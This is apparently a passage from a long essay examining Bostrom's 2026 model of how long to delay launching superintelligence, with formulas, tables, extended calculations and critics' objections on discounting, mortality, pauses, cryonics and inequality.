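### How long to wait

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is $p$ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate $r$. If the risk falls by a fraction $g$ each year, $r = -\ln(1-g)$, so a 10 percent annual fall gives $r \approx 0.105$.

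Now compare launching today with waiting a little longer. Per year of waiting, a person gets one more year of ordinary life, and the chance of a successful launch rises by $rp$. Success is worth $1/m_1$ years. But the person also has a chance $m_0$ of dying first, and so of losing a gamble worth $(1-p)/m_1$ years. The gains and losses are equal when

$$1 + \frac{rp}{m_1} = \frac{m_0(1-p)}{m_1}.$$

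Solving for $p$ gives the risk at which to launch:

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

If the risk starts higher than this, at $p_0$, the best wait is the time it takes to fall to $p^*$:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left[\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right].$$

If it starts below $p^*$, the best time to launch is now. Bostrom derives the same formula by writing out the years a person can expect if the launch happens at time $t$,

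$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1},$$

and finding the $t$ that makes this largest. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the length of life afterwards. The rule is almost the same as the one from Binder's model. The only difference is the $m_1$ in the numerator, which appears because this version also counts the ordinary years people live while they wait.

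Suppose the risk of a fatal launch starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and a person's annual hazard of death is 1/40 before launch and 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best wait is then 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to $p^*$, about 19 percent. About 21 percent of people die during the wait, but the lower launch risk raises a person's overall chance of reaching the long life from 50 percent with an immediate launch to 64 percent. Life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 910.

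If safety improves faster, people should launch sooner and at a lower risk. If the risk falls by 25 percent a year, they should wait 6.5 years and launch when it is about 8 percent. But if the risk starts at only 5 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they should launch immediately. A year of waiting would reduce the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, but about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year.

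The next table gives the launch rule and the best waiting time for several rates of progress. Bostrom does not tabulate rates of 5 and 25 percent, so those rows are calculated from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
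| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 25% | 8% | 3.3 years | 6.5 years | 8.1 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch is best when progress in reducing the risk is very slow, because people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, and also when progress is very fast, because the risk is soon low enough. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is at most about 9.6 years, which occurs when the risk falls by roughly 8 percent a year. Much longer waits are best only when the starting risk is close to 100 percent. For example, if the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is 35.5 years. If the risk stayed at 99 percent, people should never launch, because that is above the 97 percent cutoff.

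One entry in the forum copy of Bostrom's table appears to be a slip. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, it lists a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80 percent. His formula gives about 31.4 years for the 95 percent case.

Because a constant hazard exaggerates near-term deaths, realistic death rates would make all of these waits longer.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

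Bostrom then adds three refinements, each on top of the one before. The table shows the results for a risk that falls by 10 percent a year. The last column gives the risk remaining at launch if it started at 50 percent.

| Version of the model | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
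| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| Also, life becomes twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
| Also, moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

Bostrom's discount rate covers only impatience, because the mortality hazard already accounts for the chance of dying before a later year. Discounting reduces the gain from a successful launch much more than the loss from a failed one, so it favors more caution.

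The effect of discounting is small in the table but very large when safety progress is slow. Without discounting, someone who faces a 50 percent risk that falls by 0.1 percent a year should launch immediately. With a 3 percent discount rate, the best wait is 142 years, or 612 years if the risk starts at 80 percent. For people alive today, such waits amount in practice to never launching, because only about 3 percent of them would survive 142 years even under the model's constant death rate, and none would under actual death rates.

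A higher quality of life after the launch, by contrast, favors launching sooner, because delay keeps people in the worse condition for longer and some die before they can enjoy the better one. Doubling that quality cuts the best wait from 11.3 years to 6.7.

It can also reverse the effect of discounting. If life after the launch is only longer, its main benefit is far away, and an impatient person has little reason to hurry. If it is also better, part of the benefit starts on the first day, and an impatient person wants it soon. By Bostrom's formula, a higher discount rate leads to an earlier launch whenever

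$$\frac{q_1}{q_0} > 1 + \frac{m_0-m_1}{r}.$$

When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the right-hand side is about 1.23, so life has to become only about 23 percent better for impatience to be a reason to hurry. People who expect superintelligence to go well usually expect a much larger improvement.

For risk aversion, Bostrom uses the same type of function as Jones but applies it to a person's total discounted, quality-adjusted years instead of to consumption. He sets the coefficient $\gamma$ at 0.26, based on studies of how people choose between shorter and longer lives. Ignoring discounting, someone with 40 years left would then accept a coin flip between immediate death and a longer life if winning gave them roughly 102 years. This is more cautious than simply counting years, which requires 80, but less cautious than the square-root rule, which requires 160.

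When the initial risk is 50 percent, moderate risk aversion lengthens the optimal wait by 1.7 years. Bostrom also tried a second function, in which risk aversion grows with the size of the potential gain. It gave similar results in most cases and more cautious ones when the potential gain was very large.

The function behaves strangely for very short lives. At a 20 percent risk that falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 3.1 days, even though safety research achieves almost nothing in that time. The wait is worthwhile only because the function puts an enormous value on a person's first few days from now, so people gain by securing those days before they gamble. This doesn't undermine the results for longer waits, but the shorter ones aren't a sound basis for practical advice.

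### Why an infinite prize doesn't justify launching at once

If superintelligence offered an infinitely long or infinitely good life, it might seem that no risk could be too high. In the choice between now and never, that is correct. The cutoff approaches 100 percent as the prize grows. But once waiting is possible, the launch rule has a ceiling. With a discount rate $\rho$, even an infinite prize justifies an immediate launch only if the risk is below

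$$\frac{m_0+\rho}{m_0+\rho+r}.$$

This is because a larger benefit from a successful launch makes both dying while waiting and a failed launch worse, in the same proportion. Once the benefit is large enough, its size cancels out of the calculation. People should then maximize their chance of receiving it by comparing how fast they are dying with how fast the launch is becoming safer.

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year and future life is not discounted, launching is better than waiting only once the risk is down to 19.2 percent, even if survivors would live forever. The threshold is 18.6 percent if they would live 1,400 years, so extending life from 1,400 years to forever changes it very little. With a 3 percent discount rate, the threshold for living forever rises to 34 percent. Someone who faces a 50 percent risk should then wait about three and a half years, however large the benefit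 of a successful launch.

So the best launch date depends little on whether a cure for aging would add 1,000 years or a million, and much more on whether there is a cure at all. If success brings only 60 years of life instead of 1,400, and life gets no better, the risk at which it is best to launch drops to about 6 percent, a third of what it was. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is then about 19.5 years, twice as long as before.

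### A burst of progress once the system exists

In the models so far, people can launch AGI at any time and safety improves at a steady rate. Neither assumption is realistic, so Bostrom divides the future into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and its release.

During Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over to AGI. Once AGI exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems. He assumes the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for a few weeks or months, then at 25 percent for about a year. For several years after that, it falls by 5 or 10 percent a year, about as fast as in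 Phase 1, and then by 2 percent a year.

Under the simple launch rule, these rates would justify a 15-month pause if the fastest stage lasts three months, the next lasts a year, and the risk is 20 percent when AGI becomes ready. The risk falls to about 15 percent after three months and about 11 percent a year later. While it is falling at a yearly rate of 25 percent, as in the second stage, waiting is worthwhile until the risk drops below 8 percent. Once progress slows to 5 percent a year, any risk below 32 percent is low enough to launch, so the best time is the end of the second stage.

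The same pause is best if the risk starts at 50 percent, because the risk has fallen to about 28 percent by the end of the pause. If it starts at 5 percent, three months are enough. People should wait well into the slow stage only if the starting risk is very high, such as 80 percent. This is why Bostrom's own results, which include discounting, better lives and risk aversion, are so often pauses of months or a few years.

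He then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well, which is best in many scenarios. In one, AGI would normally take five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years from now. Shortening Phase 1 gives up some slow progress but reaches the fast progress in Phase 2 sooner.

This conclusion depends on the pause that follows. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent a year until AGI is ready, and that Phase 2 goes as in the example above. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch is then as follows.

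| When AGI is ready | Launch at once | Pause for 15 months first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 70% |
| In five years | 54% | 67% |

Getting AGI five years sooner raises the chance by three percentage points if developers pause when it arrives, and lowers it by four if they don't. Pausing adds 13 to 20 points. So even under assumptions that favor haste, hurrying toward AGI matters much less than being able to pause, and hurrying does harm if competition rules out a pause. Bostrom also thinks small changes to the pause matter more than small changes to the date of AGI. He thinks the pause is easier to influence too, since technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives.

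The 70 percent rate is an assumption, since nobody has observed a safety windfall of this kind. It is reasonable to expect researchers to learn more from the real system than from its predecessors, but if the rate were 10 percent throughout Phase 2, there would be no special reason to rush through Phase 1.

### Launching when the tests look good

In the next model, Bostrom makes the decision-maker uncertain about the risk, which was known in the earlier models. When AGI becomes ready, the chance of catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, each equally likely. Safety work reduces it in the same stages as before. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

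At the fastest rate of progress, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average of the seven possible risks has fallen from 50 percent to 40. Updating by Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to about 24 percent if the system passes and raises it to about 64 percent if it fails. Repeated tests separate very dangerous systems from the rest fairly well, but they are poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, because both kinds of system usually pass.

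With tests like these, the best approach is a policy that sets when to launch for each possible series of results, rather than a date chosen in advance. Bostrom computes this policy by working backwards from the latest possible date. Under the policy, launch typically comes within a year or two unless the initial risk was high. Compared with a fixed pause, testing leads to an earlier launch if the system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing.

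Testing has a small benefit in the model, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are weak and infrequent. Real tests could also show researchers what to fix. But tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails, which the model assumes they are.

### If death rates change before launch

The arrival of near-AGI systems might change the death rate. Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely be a rise than a fall. AI could help people make biological weapons, put large numbers of autonomous drones in the air or set off a major war, whereas new medicines need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world.

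Higher mortality favors an earlier launch. If the death rate doubled to 5 percent a year, the simple rule would shorten the 9.4-year wait to 4.3 years and allow a launch at a risk of 32 percent. In the two-phase model, where most pauses are short anyway, doubling mortality makes less difference.

Lower mortality has the opposite effect, even if it doesn't arrive immediately. Suppose people became confident that, within five years, medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent without AGI. Bostrom suggests that it might then make sense to launch in 50 years, which would allow half a century of safety research. Five years at today's death rates and 45 years at a tenth of them carry about the same risk of death as nine and a half years at today's rates.

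If companies such as Retro and NewLimit succeeded without AGI, they would therefore remove much of the reason to hurry toward it.

The effect is smaller for people who discount the future or expect life to improve greatly. If mortality fell at once to the level that gives a 1,400-year life expectancy, superintelligence would add no years of life, so someone who counts only years would find no risk worth taking. But someone with a 3 percent discount rate who expects life to become twice as good would still want to launch, after about 14 years instead of 6.7, at a risk of about 11 percent. In the two-phase model, Bostrom finds that pauses lengthen only moderately at a 3 percent discount rate and more at 1.5 percent.

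The old and the sick have less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Giving extra weight to the worst off also makes the best launch date earlier.

### How a pause could backfire

In the models, someone can set the launch date. In reality nobody controls it, and trying to change it can have other effects. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm.

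Some concern credibility. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If campaigners demand a pause, fail to get one, and nothing terrible happens, the public may stop listening to them. A badly designed law could add paperwork without reducing the risk.

A pause could also push research into secrecy or into less cooperative countries. A national security exemption would shift it toward the military, where it would be less open and focus more on destructive uses. Under an international agreement, some governments might cheat, and others might threaten war over suspected cheating.

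Another problem with a pause is overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI training stops, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ends, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between. In an extreme case, computers would improve so much that people could run dangerous models at home, where no government could control them. A pause would also leave people facing the dangers of existing AI for longer without better AI to help them.

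Bostrom also worries about the political effects of a pause. It might cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. Some campaigners could turn violent, and AI companies might unite defensively and push safety researchers aside. Enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of control, which might outlast its purpose.

Finally, a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. Ordinary discounting would explain the hesitation only at a rate of around 50 percent per minute. People might likewise say "not today" at each launch date. This could happen even if everyone involved were consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will always prefer to wait a few more decades, by which time a new group with the same preference will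 have replaced them.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, so his list can't show that pauses do more harm than good. Several of the dangers also exclude each other, since a pause that developers evade can't also deprive the world of superintelligence forever. He also mentions that a failed campaign might still bring more money for safety research or make governments prepare more seriously.

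How harmful a pause would be depends on who imposes it. Bostrom most favors a pause by the leading developer, which would use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But the lead may be very short. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months, which might cover the fastest stage of safety progress in his model but probably not the year that follows.

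A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy, militarization and abuse of power. Bostrom thinks it would be less likely to become permanent if officials adopted it for practical reasons than if it grew out of a mass movement against AI. A rule allowing release once a system met certain safety standards might be better in theory, but the standards would be hard to write.

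A worldwide ban with good verification would reduce the danger of military projects continuing under an exemption. It would also be the most likely to become permanent, because no one could continue the work elsewhere. Bostrom sees more promise in limited agreements. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centers were idle.

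### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom summarizes his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should move fast until they have AGI, then be prepared to slow down while they scale it up and release it, because a short pause does the most good at that stage.

He offers this only for readers who want a practical summary. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It leaves out future generations and everything he calls arcane, and it can't be used to predict what a law or treaty would do besides change the launch date. He still thinks it is relevant to policies that people adopt for other reasons. Export controls on chips, taxes on data centers and laws that make layoffs harder would probably slow AI somewhat, and anyone judging them should know whether that delay is harmful or beneficial.

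## Objections to the 2026 calculation

Bostrom posted his paper on LessWrong, whose members have debated AI risk for years, and answered several critics there. Some rejected the moral view behind the calculation, while others accepted it but criticized the model.

### The person-affecting premise

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the paper's premise settles its answer. If the current generation should gamble as much as it takes on immortality, and only AI can provide it, then people should gamble on AI. He likened the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it, which he called "deeply sociopathic". He also complained that Bostrom often leaves out the condition his claims depend on. In the paper's conclusion, for instance, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without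 reminding readers that this holds only if they count existing people alone.

Bostrom answered that the title already mentions existing people. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might belong in a "moral parliament", in which someone unsure about ethics gives several theories a share of the votes. Philosophers routinely work out what a single theory implies, and he had done the same for the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste*.

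The charge of sociopathy is unfair. The calculation gives every living person equal weight, and one commenter pointed out that many committed altruists hold person-affecting views because they would rather help people who exist than create new happy ones. Habryka is right that the person-affecting premise nearly settles the choice between launching now and never launching, but it doesn't settle the timing. At a 50 percent risk, it can support anything from launching at once to never launching, depending on how fast safety improves and how much people discount later years.

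Habryka also suggested applying the calculation to earlier generations. He thinks it would have justified staking everything on very faint hopes of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. The calculation doesn't justify hopes quite that faint. With 40 years to lose and 1,400 to gain, a gamble needs a better than 3 percent chance of success, which alchemy could not offer. But by the same calculation, a generation with a real 10 percent chance should have taken it, since that is worth 140 years on average, even though there was a 90 percent chance that nobody alive today would have been born. A defender can reply that people who never exist lose nothing, which is consistent but will persuade few readers who don't already hold the view.

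In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom is angrier about Bostrom's framing, which considers only existing people. Haggstrom counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, but he calls this restriction a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer anyone who finds the conclusions reckless by saying that they follow from the premise and aren't his recommendations. Haggstrom thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they leave for a later paper that may never appear.

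Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly predicted that people would quote the paper to give a vague sense that acceleration is good, then retreat to the narrow calculation when challenged. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no comparative advantage in staying on message. One reader replied that comparative advantage is a reason to trade, and that Bostrom knew plenty of people who would have helped him with the wording.

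That criticism seems right, but it applies to the prose and not to the results. Haggstrom also makes the results sound more extreme than they are when he notes that the paper sometimes favors an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk. This happens only if safety research achieves nothing and people don't discount later years. At a 3 percent discount rate, the paper recommends never launching in the same case.

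### What existing people want

Someone can care only about existing people and still think that years of life are a poor measure of their interests. Kulveit mainly objected that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Another commenter added that many people, religious or not, dislike the idea of biological immortality and might find a society transformed by it almost as unwelcome as extinction.

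Haggstrom suggests asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects most of them to think the question absurd, and not to answer 20 percent or even 1 percent. An advocate of the calculation could say that these people misunderstand their own interests, but Haggstrom considers that an unacceptable kind of paternalism when the price is a high risk of killing everyone. (He also thinks that a launch would need the public's informed consent.)

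Bostrom expects the effects of people's concern for each other to roughly cancel out. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might prefer an earlier one for hers. He told Kulveit that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it, and that most people already use devices they don't understand. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

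That last answer isn't good enough, because a living person's wish for humanity to outlast them counts even for someone who cares only about existing people. The argument about grandparents also works only for relatives who are already alive, since the future grandchildren a man worries about can't yet worry about him.

The commenters disagreed about how strong such wishes are. A supporter of the paper cited falling birth rates, the way people discount the future in their finances, and decades of rising carbon emissions as evidence that they are weak. Bostrom told Habryka that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who haven't been conceived yet. Habryka answered that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries. He also thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived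 happily. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones, and often leave debts behind. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

The supporter also cited a study in which Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked members of the public to compare a nearly total catastrophe with extinction, using a version of Parfit's comparison. Most people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when the question had no further context, but most did when told that survival would lead to a very good long-term future. So the concern exists, but it depends a lot on what people have in mind when they answer.

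Even moderate concern for future generations could change the launch date. One commenter reran the simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, waiting eight months maximizes their own life expectancy, at 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6 percent, compared with nearly 19 percent at eight months. Further delay reduces life expectancy only slightly at first because, close to the best date, the gain in safety nearly offsets the extra deaths from waiting.

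The commenter described this as a mild step away from the person-affecting view, but giving up a tenth of a very long life is a large sacrifice. It helps to ask what trade-off would lead someone to choose such a date. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as $B$ extra years of their own life, whether or not they live to see it. If AI is the only threat to that survival, the best launch date is the one that maximizes

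$$E(t) + B\,[1-p(t)],$$

where $E(t)$ is their own life expectancy and $p(t)$ is the risk at launch. Neither Bostrom nor the commenter reports this version. The table applies it to the standard example of a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Humanity's survival is worth | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 140 years of one's own life | 10.3 years | 17% |
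| 1,400 years | 17 years | 8% |
| 2,100 years | about 20 years | 6% |
| 14,000 years | 39 years | 0.8% |

In this example, giving up 10 percent of one's life expectancy means waiting roughly 20 years, as in the fourth row. Someone who chooses that date must value humanity's survival one and a half times as much as their own 1,400 years. A weaker preference adds only a year or so to the wait. The objection therefore applies fully only to people who care about humanity's future about as much as their own, or more. Many parents may care that much, but there is no good evidence on how many people would make that trade.

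### A certain death for 97 percent

In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of catastrophe can also be read as the share of people a launch would kill. One reader thought this undermined the argument, because if a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is acceptable, then it should also be acceptable to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Both cases give an average of 42 years, compared with the 40 that people have now, so the model would justify nearly eight billion deaths for about two more years of life per person on average.

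Bostrom replied that the simple model shows that a launch raises life expectancy at that level of risk, but not that the risk is acceptable. The model leaves out risk aversion and how the benefits are shared. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress. People who dislike inequality could also object that a lottery leaves a few people with enormously long lives and the rest with nothing, whereas everyone shares the same fate in a launch.

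The reader extended the point to the more complicated models. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32 percent, with a life expectancy of 774 years. In the model, that launch is exactly as good as one that would certainly kill 32 percent of people. The reader argued that anyone who cares at all about later generations should consider the first launch worse, because the survivors of the certain killing could rebuild. Since the killing is horrible, the reader saw no sense in calculating the best time to do something worse.

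This argument doesn't justify its step from bad outcomes to wrong actions. The killing is horrible partly because somebody deliberately sacrifices some people to benefit others. A doctor who performs a risky operation doesn't do that, even if the patient dies. Health officials likewise approve vaccines that will almost certainly kill a few people out of billions, because each person is safer with the vaccine than without it. Still, Bostrom's word "allowing", which he applies to progress, is too mild for a developer who switches on a system that has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

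The reader is right that the model, like Jones's, does not distinguish between a risk that falls on everyone at once and one that falls on people separately. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know their own chance of dying, but it matters a great deal to anyone who agrees with Parfit about extinction.

### Running the model again next year

The same reader suspected that the launch date would keep receding. Suppose the optimal delay under the model is three years today. Next year the population will again have about 40 years of life left on average, so the optimal delay might again be three years, and so on forever.

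Under the formula, this doesn't happen if safety improves as planned, because the best wait depends on the current risk. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. After five years, the risk is about 30 percent and the best wait is 4.4 years. After 9.4 years, the risk is below 19 percent and launching is the best choice in the model. New people have joined the population by then, but they don't change the result as long as the average death rate stays the same.

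The objection holds, and the launch date keeps receding, if the risk fails to fall and the people in charge keep expecting it to. If researchers promise a 10 percent improvement every year but the risk remains at 50 percent, each new calculation will give a further wait of 9.4 years. The date would also recede for a while if tests repeatedly showed that the system was more dangerous than people had thought. If the people in charge instead admit that research has stalled, an immediate launch is best in the simplest version of the model, because people would die during a wait that did nothing to reduce the risk.

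Long delays could also occur if the people in power change over time but are always fairly young and healthy, a possibility Bostrom raises himself. Even they should launch eventually if the risk keeps falling. Suppose whoever is in charge always has a 0.3 percent chance of dying per year. If the risk started at 50 percent and fell by 10 percent a year, they would launch after about 30 years, at a risk of 2 percent. If it fell by only 1 percent a year, they would wait more than a century, and nearly everyone alive at the start would be dead. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body that is free to choose the date.

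### Cryonics and medicine without AGI

A commenter who posts as quetzal_rainbow argued that the case for gambling on AI works even better for cryonics. A small chance of an enormously long life justifies a large chance of failure, and a failed cryonics attempt kills nobody else. The customer also gives up no ordinary years, since the procedure begins after legal death. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make later AI launch dates attractive, and he thought there was "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods already preserve people well enough. But he saw formidable social obstacles, because hardly anyone signs up and those who do would be cut off from their families and the society they know.

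He didn't calculate how much later the launch could be. His timing model needs only one change to show this. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of those who die during the wait can be revived after a successful launch, and that a catastrophe would destroy the preserved people along with everyone else. In place of the share still alive at launch, $e^{-m_0t}$, the model then uses the share who can benefit:

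$$c + (1-c)\,e^{-m_0t}.$$

If $c$ is one half, the best wait in the standard example rises from about 9 years to about 17, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to 8 percent. Good preservation therefore makes a cautious launch much more attractive, even to someone who cares only about their own lifespan. But the 2 percent chance of revival used earlier would add only about two months to the best wait, and a 10 percent chance would add about a year. For the whole population, $c$ is close to zero at present because almost nobody is preserved. Raising it to one half would require the procedure to work and most dying people to accept it.

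Another reader objected that the paper gives no probability that aging will be cured without AGI in the next 20 to 40 years, though it includes eight scenarios for the pace of safety research and several levels of risk aversion. A supporter answered that Bostrom had covered this when he examined falling death rates. The reader replied that the paper shows what would follow if death rates fell, but not how likely that is, so most of the tables implicitly treat the chance as nearly zero. Bostrom added no numbers, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that any treatment would have to be cheap enough to reach most of the world. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which would be another reason to pause late.

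This objection is stronger than the supporter allowed. Suppose there is a chance $b$ each year of a cure for aging that doesn't need AGI and that gives everyone the full 1,400 years. After that, someone who counts only years of life has no reason to take any risk with AI. Waiting now has the additional benefit that such a cure might arrive, and the launch rule becomes

$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r+b}.$$

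The hope of a cure has the same effect as faster safety research. If $b = 2\%$, the chance of a cure within 20 years is about one in three. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, this changes little. The cutoff below which people should launch drops from 19 percent to 16, and they should launch after 10.7 years instead of 9.4 if no cure has come by then. When the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the cutoff drops from 69 percent to 44, so a launch at a 50 percent risk is no longer worthwhile. If safety research has stalled completely, the cutoff drops from 97 percent to 54.

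The missing probability matters most where the paper favors the most dangerous launches. A 2 percent yearly chance may well be too optimistic, because no longevity company has yet shown that a treatment slows aging in people. But the 97 percent figure holds only if the chance stays almost zero for as long as people are willing to wait.

Bostrom also argued against waiting too long even if medicine improves, because a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of social order could kill most people now alive without making humanity extinct. Those deaths matter enormously on the person-affecting view, though they hardly matter to someone who cares only about whether humanity eventually recovers. If both individuals and civilization could be made safe, he thinks the person-affecting view would favor a much slower and more cautious pace.

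### Servitude and unequal treatment

The calculation includes death, ordinary life and a long good life. The commenter cousin_it thinks it omits a likely fourth outcome, in which AI leaves large numbers of people in permanent servitude. This could happen even if AI obeyed its makers, because if a few powerful people made AI loyal to themselves, nobody else could ever remove them.

Other readers doubted that the powerful would want this. They argued that forced labor has no economic purpose once machines do everything better, and that a selfish ruler with unlimited wealth might give everyone a comfortable life because it would cost him almost nothing. Cousin_it replied that powerful people often want to feel superior to others, whether or not they profit from it. Someone suggested that Bostrom had excluded such outcomes as arcane. That exclusion would be hard to defend, since oppression has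 been common throughout history and a technology that can keep people alive for centuries can also prolong their suffering.

Including such outcomes can lower the acceptable risk a great deal. Let $s$ be the chance of 1,400 years that are as bad as the hoped-for years are good, and let $x$ be the chance of extinction. A launch is then better than never launching only if

$$x + 2s < 97\%.$$

Each percentage point of this outcome counts as much as two points of extinction. If the bad years are ten times as bad as the good years are good, each point counts as much as 11 points of extinction, and a chance of about 9 percent is enough to rule out launching even with no risk of extinction. Any estimate of how bad such a life could be, or how likely it is, is a guess, including an estimate that the chance is zero.

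The danger cousin_it raises isn't necessarily a reason to delay. The safety research in Bostrom's model makes AI more likely to do what its makers want, which doesn't help if the makers are the danger. Waiting would reduce the danger only if governments used the time to limit whoever controls the system. A government that enforced a pause badly could also gain the kind of power cousin_it fears.

Even if AI goes well, some people may not get the treatments. Bostrom acknowledges that people in the leading country might benefit more than others, but he sets such questions aside in the paper. Suppose that only 10 percent of people get the 1,400 years and the rest keep their 40. The average after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the break-even risk is 77 percent, which is still very high. But the average doesn't show that people's interests conflict. The 90 percent who get no treatment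 gain no years, so unless their lives improve in other ways, any risk of death makes them worse off. Hepatitis C drugs spread slowly, which suggests that this concern is plausible, at least for the first few years or decades.

### The deaths that delay causes

Supporters think the critics overlook the people who would die during a pause. One wrote that LessWrong treats the subject as taboo, although those people include its readers and their parents. He said that even if AI were more dangerous than he believes, he would still reject the impersonal view, which he thinks gives almost no weight to people alive today. But he acknowledged that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

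One critic replied that many people on the forum are terrified that AI will kill them and their children. He wrote that they often reason and post about the far future, but it isn't at the center of what they feel. Another critic pointed out that rapid AI development could hurt people alive today in other ways, such as by causing mass unemployment or concentrating power in a few hands.

Another dispute was over whether a pause would harm the people who die during it or merely fail to save them. One commenter compared a factory whose pollution gives someone cancer with a scientist who retires a year before she would have found the cure. The cancer patient can reasonably sue the factory but not the scientist. The supporter answered that a government that forbids research stops it by force, whereas the scientist chooses to stop. He is right about that difference, and the deaths matter whether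 they are called harm or a failure to save. But a government may forbid a treatment that could kill people who never asked for it, and the patients who might have benefited have no automatic right to it.

The supporters' complaint is fair against anyone who ignores the deaths that would occur during a pause. It doesn't justify launching earlier than Bostrom's models imply, because those models already include the deaths and, if anything, include too many. The timing of a launch should depend on the actual death rate, since success would give an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old the same 1,400 years. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the actual world rate, though the rate among people now living would rise as they age. If it averaged 1 percent over the wait, the best time to launch in the standard example would be after about 17 years, at a risk of 8 percent.

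## How the acceptable risk differs between developers and the public

Bostrom's timing model assumes everyone has 40 years left to live. In reality, people's prospects vary a great deal, so no single launch date is best for everyone.

### The best wait at different ages

In the standard example from Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch superintelligence, the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Bostrom doesn't publish waiting times for individuals, so the figures here are new calculations using his formula. Someone with 55 years left should wait about 12 years and launch at a risk of 14 percent. Someone with 40 years left should wait 9.4 years. Someone with 9 years left should launch now, because the highest risk they should accept under the formula is 51 percent.

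These figures use a constant chance of dying. The best launch date really depends on the chance of dying around that date, which for a young person is far below one divided by the years they have left. If $m(t)$ is a person's hazard after waiting $t$ years, they should launch once the risk falls to

$$p^*(t) = \frac{m(t)-m_1}{m(t)+r}.$$

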